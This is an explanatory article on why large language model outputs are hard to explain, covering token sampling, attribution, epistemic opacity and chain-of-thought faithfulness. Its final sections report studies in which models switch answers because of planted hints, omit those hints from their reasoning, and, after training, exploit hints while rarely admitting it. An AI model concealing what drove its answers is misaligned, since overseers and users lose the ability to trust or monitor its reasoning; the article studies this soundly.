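# Explainability limits of large language models and trust in research

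## How does a language model produce text, and what would explain it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Scientists use the models at every stage of a study, from the literature review to the data analysis and the final draft, as Barolo describes in *From Tokens to Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Explainability is the branch of AI research that tries to say why a model produced a given output. To judge such an explanation, a reader needs a rough idea of how the model turns a request into text.

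### How a model writes a sentence

The software puts the developer's standing instructions in front of the user's request (the prompt) and adds any earlier turns of the conversation. Together these form the context, which the software then cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split into more pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model's vocabulary typically contains between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens.

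For each token, the program looks up an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token's meaning. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, largely by multiplying and adding. The multipliers are the model's weights, which are set during training. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has made publicly available, has about 405 billion of them across 126 layers. The intermediate results that the layers compute are called activations, and they depend on the input text, while the weights stay the same.

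Much of a layer's work is combining each token with the tokens before it, which engineers call attention. The layer computes three further lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with another's key, entry by entry, and sums the products. A high sum means the second token matters for the first. The layer then adds up the values in proportion to these scores and combines the total with the token's running list. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" starts with the same embedding in every sentence, but by the last layer its activations differ greatly between a sentence about a river and one about depositing money.

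After the last layer, the program converts the activations at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a researcher has asked for a paragraph of a literature review about an imaginary medicine, Drug X, and the model has so far written "Drug X reduced relapse by". The table gives invented numbers for the next token, assuming a vocabulary of only four tokens.

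| Next token | Score | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| half | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains it using its own four-word vocabulary. If token *i* has the score *u*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*u*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*u*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The program then draws a token by generating a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "30" for anything up to 0.40, "25" from there to 0.70, "40" up to 0.90 and "half" above that. If the number is 0.27, the program appends "30" to the context, runs the longer text through the layers, and gets new probabilities, in which "%" is presumably near the top. The loop ends when the program draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

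If the random number had been 0.52, the review would have reported a 25% reduction for Drug X, even with the same model, weights and prompt. The 0.40 is the probability of "30" as the next token in this text, not the probability that the drug cuts relapse by 30%.

A program could avoid random sampling by always taking the most probable token. The same context would then give the same text every time, but such text tends to be generic and repetitive. If the program instead draws from the raw probabilities, it sometimes picks an odd token that spoils the sentence, because there are thousands of these tokens and their small probabilities add up. The usual compromise is to divide every score by a number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.5, as in the last column, makes the most probable token even more likely, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities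 more equal. Users do not always control this setting. Barolo notes that GPT-5, for example, no longer offers it.

### What training puts into the weights

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is trained on a large body of text, trillions of tokens for recent models, mostly from web pages but also from books and encyclopedias. At every position, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a parlour game in which a player guesses a hidden text word by word and is told the right answer after each miss. The task is only prediction, but predicting well draws on a great deal of knowledge. For example, a model is better at continuing "The square root of 4 is" if its weights capture some arithmetic.

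After pretraining, a model does little more than continue text. In an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, a user asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further. In instruction tuning, it learns to predict the responses in a large collection of instructions paired with responses. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate responses, and the algorithm makes the preferred one more probable. The preferred response only has to be judged better than the other, so it can still be false. In one preference dataset that Jurafsky and Martin quote, the preferred response falsely claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods "smoothies".

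The last stage rewards responses that a program marks as correct, mainly in mathematics. Developers can extend this method to other tasks by checking formal properties, such as a response's length or whether it contains a keyword, but these checks do not assess the content.

For a sentence about Drug X, the model would have learned from pretraining how medical reviews report effects, with a drug, an outcome and a percentage, then a name and a year in brackets. The later stages would make the model likely to answer a request for a review paragraph with one, in a form that raters like. After training, the weights no longer change, and a conversation alters only the context and the activations. Many systems also allow the model to write a search command. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the context, where they influence the following tokens just as the prompt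 does.

### Four meanings of "why did it write that?"

When the loop stops, the draft contains the sentence "Drug X reduced relapse by 30% (Author, 2019)". A co-author asks why the model wrote it. An explanation answers a why-question, and *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of the field, reports a view from philosophy that what makes an explanation good depends on the question. The co-author's question could mean at least four things.

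She may be asking which activations in which layers of the model raised the score of "30". Researchers often answer such questions in terms of features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something people can name. Questions about causes also tend to involve a comparison. *Position* (2026), which treats explainability as a search for causes, pairs the question of why a model made a specific decision for a given input with the question of why the decision would differ if the input had been different. In this case, she could ask whether "30" would still have the highest score if the prompt named another drug.

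Or she may be asking where the sentence came from. Some training documents, or some search results in the context, influenced it more than others. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call identifying such training documents contributive attribution. A typical method scores every training document by its importance to the output.

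The co-author can also ask the model the question. The loop then runs again with her question at the end of the context, so the reason she gets is also generated text. Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the same loop produces it.

Finally, she may want to know what evidence supports the claim. An answer would be a trial in which relapse fell by 30%. Worledge and colleagues call the search for such a source corroborative attribution. They start from an older test, which a source P passes for a statement s if a reader can properly say "According to P, s". She is asking whether the model *should* have written the sentence. *Explaining Explanations* separates "why" from "why should", and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, makes a similar distinction. It defines a justification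 as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how it was reached.

The two kinds of attribution are easy to confuse because both produce a list of documents. Worledge and colleagues write them in one notation. An evaluator *v*(*z*, *s*) scores a piece of the output *z*, here "30%", together with a possible source *s*, and the source is listed if the score reaches a cutoff. For corroboration, *v* measures whether the source supports the statement, and for contribution, whether it influenced the model. A contributing source in their sense must come from the training data, while a corroborating one may come from anywhere.

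Suppose a librarian finds the 2019 trial, and it does report a 30% reduction. The trial may still have been missing from the training text and from every search result, and the model may have given "30" the highest probability because round percentages often follow the words "reduced relapse by". The co-author would know that the claim is true and well supported, but not how the model arrived at it. Worledge and colleagues make the general point that checking a fact against an outside source does little to explain why the model generated it. If the fact turns out to be wrong, the check gives developers little help in correcting the model.

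A document can also have a strong influence on the sentence and still misreport the trial, or have nothing to do with the drug, since attribution methods sometimes flag training texts whose content is irrelevant to the output. A complete record of the computation would show how "30" came to score higher than "25", but it would contain no data from the trial's patients. Nor would it settle why the sentence contains 30 rather than 25, because the computation only assigned them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30. The random number 0.27 then selected 30.

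The reason the model gives is separate from all of these. If asked about the figure, the model might reply that a randomised trial found it. That reply is a new output with its own causes. It may or may not match the computation that produced the figure, and in either case the trial it names may be real or imaginary.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Writers disagree on how to use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* adopts a definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats "explainability" as a synonym. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) find that some researchers use the words interchangeably while others keep them apart. The paper distinguishes local explainability, which concerns single outputs, from mechanistic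 interpretability, which concerns a model's inner workings. Jurafsky and Martin also relate "interpretability" to the structures and computations inside the model.

Researchers agree more on the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged their colleagues to make in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A faithful explanation describes what caused the output, while a plausible one convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. They worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with none. The co-author of the review faces a milder risk, since a fluent account of how the 30% came about could persuade her to skip the search that would have exposed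 a mistake.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which its decision supposedly rested. It actually highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights give a false account of what drove the system's decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore lists utility as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility, and holds that each needs its own evaluation.

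Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human raters measure plausibility instead. Preference alignment uses their judgements to help set a model's weights, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that such training may work against faithfulness when a model explains its own answers. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the same tension between plausibility and faithfulness in older, simpler kinds of machine learning, and expect it to be worse in language models because of their size and design.

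Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model actually does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to establish for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use, rather than label it simply faithful or unfaithful. The standard applies only to claims about causes: claims about the computation, claims about a document's influence, and the model's own account of why it wrote "30". It does not apply to whether the 2019 trial found a 30% reduction, which is a fact about the trial rather than the model.

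## In what sense is generated text unexplainable?

The weights, the context and a random number together cause every token in the sentence about Drug X. People don't know those causes, or don't know them in a form that would answer the co-author's question. Philosophers of science call this opacity. They first developed the idea for computer simulations, and most of it also applies to language models.

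### Humphreys's definition

Most later writers use a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. Under this definition, a process is opaque to X even if X knows all but one of the relevant elements. Humphreys leaves it to the reader to define partial and full opacity. An obvious definition of full opacity would be that X knows none of the relevant elements.

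The claim that language models are opaque is incomplete until someone specifies to whom and when. A model can be opaque to a co-author in ways that it is not to the engineer who trained it, and the co-author could learn some of what she does not know within days.

Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X exactly when X, being the kind of agent it is, could never know every relevant element. The definition does not mention a time because waiting or studying would not help. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He traces this to the 1940s, when electronic computers began to carry out the steps between a theory and its applications.

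Much depends on the word "relevant", and Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant will vary with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down. For generated text, relevance also varies with the question. The random number 0.27 is relevant to why the draft has 30 rather than 25, but not to whether the drug cut relapse by 30%. If the software did not save the number, part of the answer to the co-author's "why" may be permanently lost, but someone assessing the drug would not need it.

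### Secrecy, skill and scale

The definition leaves open why X lacks the knowledge. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026) list in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Burrell's third source also includes the form of the computation. A learning algorithm optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once, which does not match how people reason and attach meaning to things. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a philosopher's 2026 blog post, treats this third source as a variant of Humphreys's notion.

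Each source calls for a different remedy.

| Source of opacity | Published weights | Published training data | Training in the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Ends for the weights | Ends for the data | Remains |
| Lack of skill | Remains | Remains | Ends |
| Scale and form | Remains, but outsiders can study the model | Remains, but outsiders can search the data | Remains |

Publishing both weights and data would still leave gaps. Kathleen Creel, whose scheme Doboszewski and Elder also describe, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran on a given occasion, including its hardware and input. A chatbot user who has the published weights may still not know the developer's standing instructions or which search results the software added to the context. Training text that runs to trillions of tokens also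 remains opaque after a developer releases it, because no one can read it all.

A scientist can learn from a textbook how attention works and why temperature matters. This knowledge partly explains the model's output, but it applies to every sentence the model writes, so she cannot use it to explain why a particular sentence contains "30".

### How a network learns and what it learns

Language models are a kind of deep neural network, a program built in layers. The philosopher Florian Boge (2022) argues that the opacity of these networks has two dimensions, *how* they learn and *what* they learn.

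A large language model learns through millions or billions of small changes to its weights during training. Buijsman and Durán (2024) point out in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that there are too many weights for anyone to monitor this process directly. The model learns the patterns in the data that its predictions come to rely on. A researcher who fully understands the training procedure can still be wrong about which patterns the model has learned.

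In a climate science case described by Buijsman and Durán, Rasp and colleagues trained a network on the output of a detailed physical model so that the network could replace the slow part of a climate simulation. It was accurate on the test data but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin, which was beyond anything in the training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh concluded that the network had picked up correlations in the training runs without representing convection, the physical process behind them. The failure revealed something about what the network had learned without anyone having to trace how its weights had changed.

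Boge treats the two dimensions as independent because researchers can investigate either one without the other. They can follow how information moves through the layers during training and ignore what the data are about. They can also remove one quantity from the data, such as a particle's mass, and see whether the predictions get worse.

For Drug X, asking *what* the network learned means asking whether its weights contain information about the 2019 trial or only a tendency to put round percentages after "reduced relapse by". The co-author's question is narrower because it concerns one output. Anders Søgaard's terms, which Doboszewski and Elder mention alongside Boge's, fit this question better. Søgaard uses "inference-opacity" when people cannot say why a given input led to a given output, and "training-opacity" when they cannot say why the weights have their values.

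### From a calculator to an open model

Whether a machine counts as opaque depends on which of these definitions is used. Suppose a student multiplies 347 by 28 on a pocket calculator. She does not know how the circuit carries digits, so the calculator is opaque to her if those steps are relevant. The steps are arguably not relevant if she needs only the product, which she could confirm by long multiplication. The opacity is not essential in either case, since she could follow every step with a circuit diagram and a few hours. Beisbart (2021) roughly describes opacity as difficulty in accessing a system's workings, and a calculator is hardly opaque by that standard.

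The calculator also shows that speed matters less than one might expect. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing Humphreys's earlier book *Extending Ourselves*, describes a process as opaque if it runs too fast for people to follow in detail or if no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs. A calculator runs too fast to follow, but anyone can repeat its few steps slowly.

A climate simulation has an explicit algorithm but far too many steps for people to repeat, so by Humphreys's reasoning it is essentially opaque to them. Scientists nevertheless wrote its equations and can point to the variable that stands for temperature. Eric Winsberg, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, instead attributes the opacity to the fact that modellers do not always know which features of a climate model account for its successes and failures. This ignorance need not come from the number of steps.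 Doboszewski and Elder find it in simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

Most users of a closed commercial language model face all of Burrell's sources of opacity. The company's engineers can inspect the weights, the training text and the standing instructions, but a scientist who pays for access cannot. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, divides what the scientist lacks into data transparency (knowing and having access to the training data) and algorithmic transparency (understanding why the algorithm gave a particular output).

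In August 2023 one of them also asked ChatGPT and Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini, to summarise Andy Clark's book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* and then to say where the information came from. Bard mentioned online articles and essays about the book. When asked which ones, it replied that it could not help. Even a complete list would not have established where the information came from, because the list would itself have been generated text. Chatbots that search the web now often attach links, which help a reader check a claim but do not disclose the training data.

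If the developer publishes the weights, a scientist with enough hardware can run the model herself, record every activation and repeat the run with the same random numbers. She may still lack the training text, which the developer can withhold. Publishing the weights also doesn't make the computation any smaller. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication per token, so Llama 3.1 405B needs about 405 billion multiplications to score the candidates for the next token. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 12,800 years.

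Buijsman and Durán note that machine-learning models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. Even in an open language model, a researcher cannot look up a weight labelled "relapse rate" the way a climate scientist can look up the temperature variable in the climate simulation.

### Why seeing every step is not enough

Anyone can inspect all of the arithmetic that produces generated text, so it may seem odd to call the process opaque. The only obstacle might seem to be the amount of work, which people could share.

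The calculation could be divided among many people, as Gaspard de Prony did during the French Revolution when he organised a large group of human computers to produce mathematical tables. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how each of them needed to understand only her own step, while a leading mathematician could in principle check the whole. Charles Babbage later modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement. By the same method, 12,800 people could work out the scores for one token of the review in a year, and a supervisor could check any multiplication. They would confirm that "30" gets the score 1.39, but the co-author would still not know whether the figure reflects the 2019 trial or a habit of phrasing.

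Humphreys quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that explains the difficulty. If a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise in it the properties of water that interest people, such as turbulence, entropy and temperature. Those properties belong to a higher level of description. The molecular record determines the temperature, but a reader with no concept of temperature would not find it there.

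Physicists had that concept before they had computers. Humphreys observes that some simulations of many simple interacting agents produce large-scale patterns that need new descriptions and that nobody could have found without running the simulation. Language models are closer to these simulations. Researchers who look for features in the activations are trying to supply the missing concepts, but their work is still incomplete.

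The answer to the puzzle thus depends on what belongs in R, the set of relevant elements. If R contains only the multiplications, the open model is opaque to each of the 12,800 people but transparent to the group as a whole. If R also contains the higher-level patterns, the model is opaque to the group too, however carefully its members check. The second reading is closer to what scientists want from an explanation, which is to learn what would have happened under other conditions. Doboszewski and Elder report that a main reason people think opaque models limit understanding is that such answers are hard to extract. They add that this view is controversial.

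The co-author can get some of these answers by experiment, for instance by running the model again with another drug's name in the prompt. But each run covers only one case, and to predict the next she needs a generalisation that the arithmetic does not provide.

Humphreys compares this situation with large scientific collaborations, in which no single member understands the whole, but holds that the sources of opacity are very different. In a collaboration, the co-author could at least ask the person who ran the statistics, whereas none of the 12,800 people could tell her why the model prefers round numbers, because each would know only some of the products.

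### Text that reads as if it had an author

Much of this applies equally to a network that predicts the weather. But a weather model produces maps and numbers, in which nobody looks for an author's thinking, while a language model's output contains reasons. The review might continue, "This is probably because the drug reduces sensitivity to stress." In a human author's paper, that sentence would describe the drug and also give some idea of why the author believes the result. In generated text, it still describes the drug, truly or falsely, but it is no evidence of how the program arrived at "30%", although readers can easily take it as such.

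Heersmink and colleagues describe how the interface adds to this impression. They borrow the philosopher Don Ihde's term "quasi-other" for a machine that people sometimes relate to as more than an object but less than an animal or a person. In 2023, ChatGPT's answers appeared word by word, as if someone were typing. Bard took a few seconds before it displayed a whole answer, which could look like thinking. Both used "I" and could handle follow-up questions.

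The paper then contrasts the opacity of the data and the algorithm with two ways in which a chatbot is transparent. Phenomenological transparency means that users hardly notice a tool while using it. A skilled carpenter thinks about the nail rather than the hammer, and an experienced chatbot user stops noticing the text box. Informational transparency means that the user understands the output without effort. A sentence such as "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" is clear to anyone who reads basic English. Neither kind reveals anything about the training data or the computation. Heersmink and colleagues suggest that both kinds of transparency make conversation flow, and that this flow, together with the chatbot's human-like manner, can lead some users to trust answers without good grounds.

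A tool becomes noticeable again when it breaks down, as a computer mouse does when its battery dies. A chatbot becomes noticeable when the user recognises an answer as wrong. In March 2023, ChatGPT stated that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815. Someone who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 will question that date, but other readers would have no reason to. When asked for an essay with references, Bard cited a 2012 book by "Sutton, J., & Levy, P." that does not exist. An expert on the topic could guess that the name came from John Sutton, a real philosopher in the field, while a novice might think the book was real. "Drug X reduced relapse by 25%" would read as smoothly as the same sentence with 30%.

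This account rests on philosophical analysis and a handful of conversations with chatbots that have since changed a great deal. It makes a plausible case that fluent text can hide a model's opacity from the person it affects. Experiments are needed to find out how often this misleads working scientists.

### In principle, or only for now?

Opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill need not be permanent, because a company can publish its data and a scientist can take a course. Whether the rest is permanent again depends on what counts as relevant.

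Humphreys's case for essential opacity is strong if the relevant elements are the single multiplications, because no amount of study will let a human do 405 billion of them. Manfred Stöckler had objected that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without a computer. Humphreys calls this kind of remark a philosophical fantasy because it imagines a person without human limits. He compares those limits to our inability, even in principle, to see atoms. He also insists that time matters in science, since a weather model that took a million years to run could not predict the weather. Anyone who says "in principle" therefore has to specify whose abilities they mean. An immortal calculator could work through every step of a language model, but whether people can work through a computation depends on its size. Humphreys himself notes that people ran the first versions of some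 well-known simulations, including John Conway's Game of Life, by hand.

To show that the opacity of the higher-level patterns is only temporary, researchers would have to produce a description of the model that is short enough to read, uses concepts people can grasp, and is faithful to the model, even on new prompts. Something similar could happen in physics. Scientists can solve the equations of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, only numerically. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss asked what would change if mathematicians invented new functions that solved such equations exactly. Humphreys answered that the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would then disappear. So even opacity that no one can overcome by following the steps of a computation may end if someone finds a method that doesn't require following them.

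To show that the patterns will always be opaque, someone would have to prove that every sufficiently accurate description of the model is too long or too strange for people to use. The number of weights does not prove this. A litre of air contains far more molecules than any language model has weights, yet temperature and pressure describe it well for many purposes. The comparison is slightly too optimistic, though, because air molecules are largely interchangeable, while a language model's weights must hold many unrelated facts about drugs, rivers and square roots. A short description could explain how the model closes a bracket but omit most of what it has learned about medicine.

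The answer may therefore differ from one output to the next. To learn where "30" came from, the co-author needs a faithful account of only the part of the computation that raised that token's score, not of all 405 billion weights. Such an account may exist even if nobody ever describes the whole model.

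## Can a model explain its own answers?

The easiest way to learn what raised the score of "30" would be to ask the model. The co-author can do that after reading the sentence, and she can also read the chain of thought that came before it, if the software displays one. Only the chain of thought could have helped to cause the figure, because the model answers her question after producing the figure.

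### Reasons before and after the answer

The figure is already in the context when the user types "Why 30%?", so nothing in the reply can have produced it. If the random number used in sampling had been 0.52, the context would have contained "25", and the model would probably have defended 25% just as fluently. It could not have identified the random draw that decided between the two figures, because the random number never enters the context.

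A chain of thought is in the context when the model scores the candidates for the figure, so attention can draw on it. But the activations may have made "30" the likely answer as soon as the model had processed the prompt, in which case the model would have given that figure without the written steps. Reading the chain more closely does not settle this because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Researchers need cases in which they know one cause of the answer, and the simplest way to get them is to introduce the cause themselves.

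### The hint test

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a kind of experiment that tests whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. Suppose a model picks C on a multiple-choice chemistry question. The researcher asks again, adding only a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and this time the model picks B. Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the remark probably caused the switch. The researcher then reads the chain of thought, which may refer to the professor's opinion or may give only chemical arguments for B.

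The usual score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If 20 answers out of 100 switch to the hinted option and the reasoning for 5 of those 20 mentions the hint, the score is 25%. The score excludes the other 80 answers because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

Turpin's group tested models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They attributed answers to authority figures and also tried less obvious cues, such as worked examples whose correct options followed a positional pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, and the chains of thought did not mention them, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extends the method to newer models.

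In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. The researchers added six kinds of hint to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public weights, did so 39% of the time. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct final answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. In another experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

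How often a model mentions a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Helpful hints are the more worrying case for a scientist because her prompts are full of them. If she writes "I think relapse fell by about 30%, please summarise the evidence", she has given the model a hint without first getting its answer to the same question with no hint, as a hint test would. The model may then write "30" because of her remark and support the figure with a paragraph about trials.

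### Twelve open-weight models in 2026

Chen's figures come from two models that developers have since replaced several times. Young repeated the test in February and March 2026 on twelve models with public weights from nine developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Nvidia. The questions came from two standard sets, with 300 from MMLU across 57 academic subjects and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that specialists wrote so that outsiders could not easily guess the answers. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six different hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young set the temperature to zero, which largely rules out random sampling as the reason for a switched answer.

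In 10,276 cases, across five of the six hint types, a model switched from its original answer to the wrong one suggested by the hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought in each of these cases acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its parameter count did.

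Most of the twelve models did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Chen's study, though even the best left out the hint in about one case in ten. These results don't necessarily show progress. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in Chen's study, but the prompts, the version of the model and the instructions to the judge differed, and any of these could account for much of the gap.

Reasoning models produce a thinking text and then a separate answer, so a user who reads only the answer may miss a hint mentioned in the thinking text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked" in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen a wrong option suggested by a hint. Both texts contained a keyword in 32.4% of cases, only the thinking text in 55.4%, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme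 example, with keywords in the thinking text in 93% of its 819 cases and in none of its answers.

The keyword search can produce false matches because its list includes common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in a chain of thought that has nothing to do with the hint. The length of the thinking texts makes such matches more likely. The search also misses paraphrases. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but these errors would not easily explain such a wide gap between the two texts. A scientist who reads only the finished paragraph will often miss an influence that she could have found in the reasoning.

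Young's abstract for *Lie to Me* suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress it in their answers, but the data don't establish this. Young's later paper offers a simpler hypothesis, that the omission is a by-product of training. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct does not encourage complete answer text or legible reasoning. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason from such rewards alone, mixed languages and was hard to read.

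### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The judge's instructions strongly affect the results. In a separate paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways. Young first used 38 text patterns to catch phrases such as "the professor suggested" and found that 74.4% of the chains acknowledged the hint. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also voted on the cases that the patterns missed. It was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

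The table compares the patterns-plus-panel method with the Sonnet judge for each type of hint.

| What the hint consists of | Patterns plus panel | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A supposed earlier answer by the model | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information about how a program will grade the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
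| An answer from leaked material | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Most of the disagreement is in the professor cases. A chain of thought might mention that a professor favours B, go through the chemistry, and conclude that the chemistry supports B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. The Sonnet judge may not, because the text gives the chemistry as the reason for choosing B. In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, only the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only the Sonnet judge did.

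The two methods gave the same verdict in 56.5% of the professor cases, only slightly more often than expected by chance. One method labeled 97.3% of the cases "acknowledged" and the other 53.9%, and two judges who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree about 53.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06, for the professor cases and 0.42 for hints about grading.

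The scoring method also changes the models' rankings. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the patterns and panel (98.9%) but seventh under the Sonnet judge (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, rises from ninth to third. A laboratory looking for the model with the most honest reasoning could therefore choose a different one depending on the method. Young does not claim that any of the methods is correct and asks researchers to report a range.

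The stricter standard is closer to what the co-author needs. She wants to know whether her remark about 30% produced the figure, and a chain of thought that repeats the remark before attributing the figure to a trial would mislead her. But the strict judge is a language model that reads text, so it can assess whether the chain presents the hint as a reason, not measure what happened in the activations. Young's three papers also rest on the same set of runs, so they do not confirm one another.

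A more basic objection to treating these rates as measures of how faithful a model's reasoning is in general is that the test checks for only one cause, which the researcher chose because it was easy to plant. A chain of thought can omit that cause and still contain steps on which the answer depended. For example, a student might glimpse the result of a long calculation on a neighbour's paper and then work through the calculation to confirm it. Her written work omits the glimpse, but she still used that work to check the answer. For this reason, some researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can detect a behaviour of interest from the reasoning text. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that reasoning can be very useful to a monitor even when it is an incomplete record of the computation.

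The objection also applies to chains of thought that pass the test. If a chain states that the model followed the professor, its other sentences may still have had no effect on the answer.

### When the written steps do the work

A more direct test is to change a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing steps. The answers depended heavily on the chain of thought in some tasks and much less in others.

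Whether a model's written reasoning helps produce its answer depends partly on how many steps the problem requires. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it must write something. If a problem needs more steps, the model can write an intermediate result, which enters the context and gives the later steps the input they need. On an easy problem, the layers can reach the answer before the model writes any reasoning, so the reasoning that follows may be only a commentary on that answer.

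Suppose the software finds a report of the 2019 trial, and the chain of thought reads: "60 of 200 patients relapsed on placebo and 42 of 200 on Drug X. That is 18 fewer, and 18/60 = 30%." The co-author can check the division herself. If she can edit the chain, she can also change 42 to 45 and let the model continue. If the model now writes "15 fewer" and "25%", the written count helped determine the percentage. If it still writes 30%, the percentage probably came from somewhere else, such as the trial's abstract.

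A modern model could do this small calculation without writing out the steps, so she should not assume how the test will turn out. The chain would be stronger evidence if the review had to combine 14 trials with different doses and follow-up times, because the model is unlikely to reach the pooled figure in a single pass. By contrast, "I recall that the 2019 trial was well designed and reported 30%" contains no step needed to calculate the figure.

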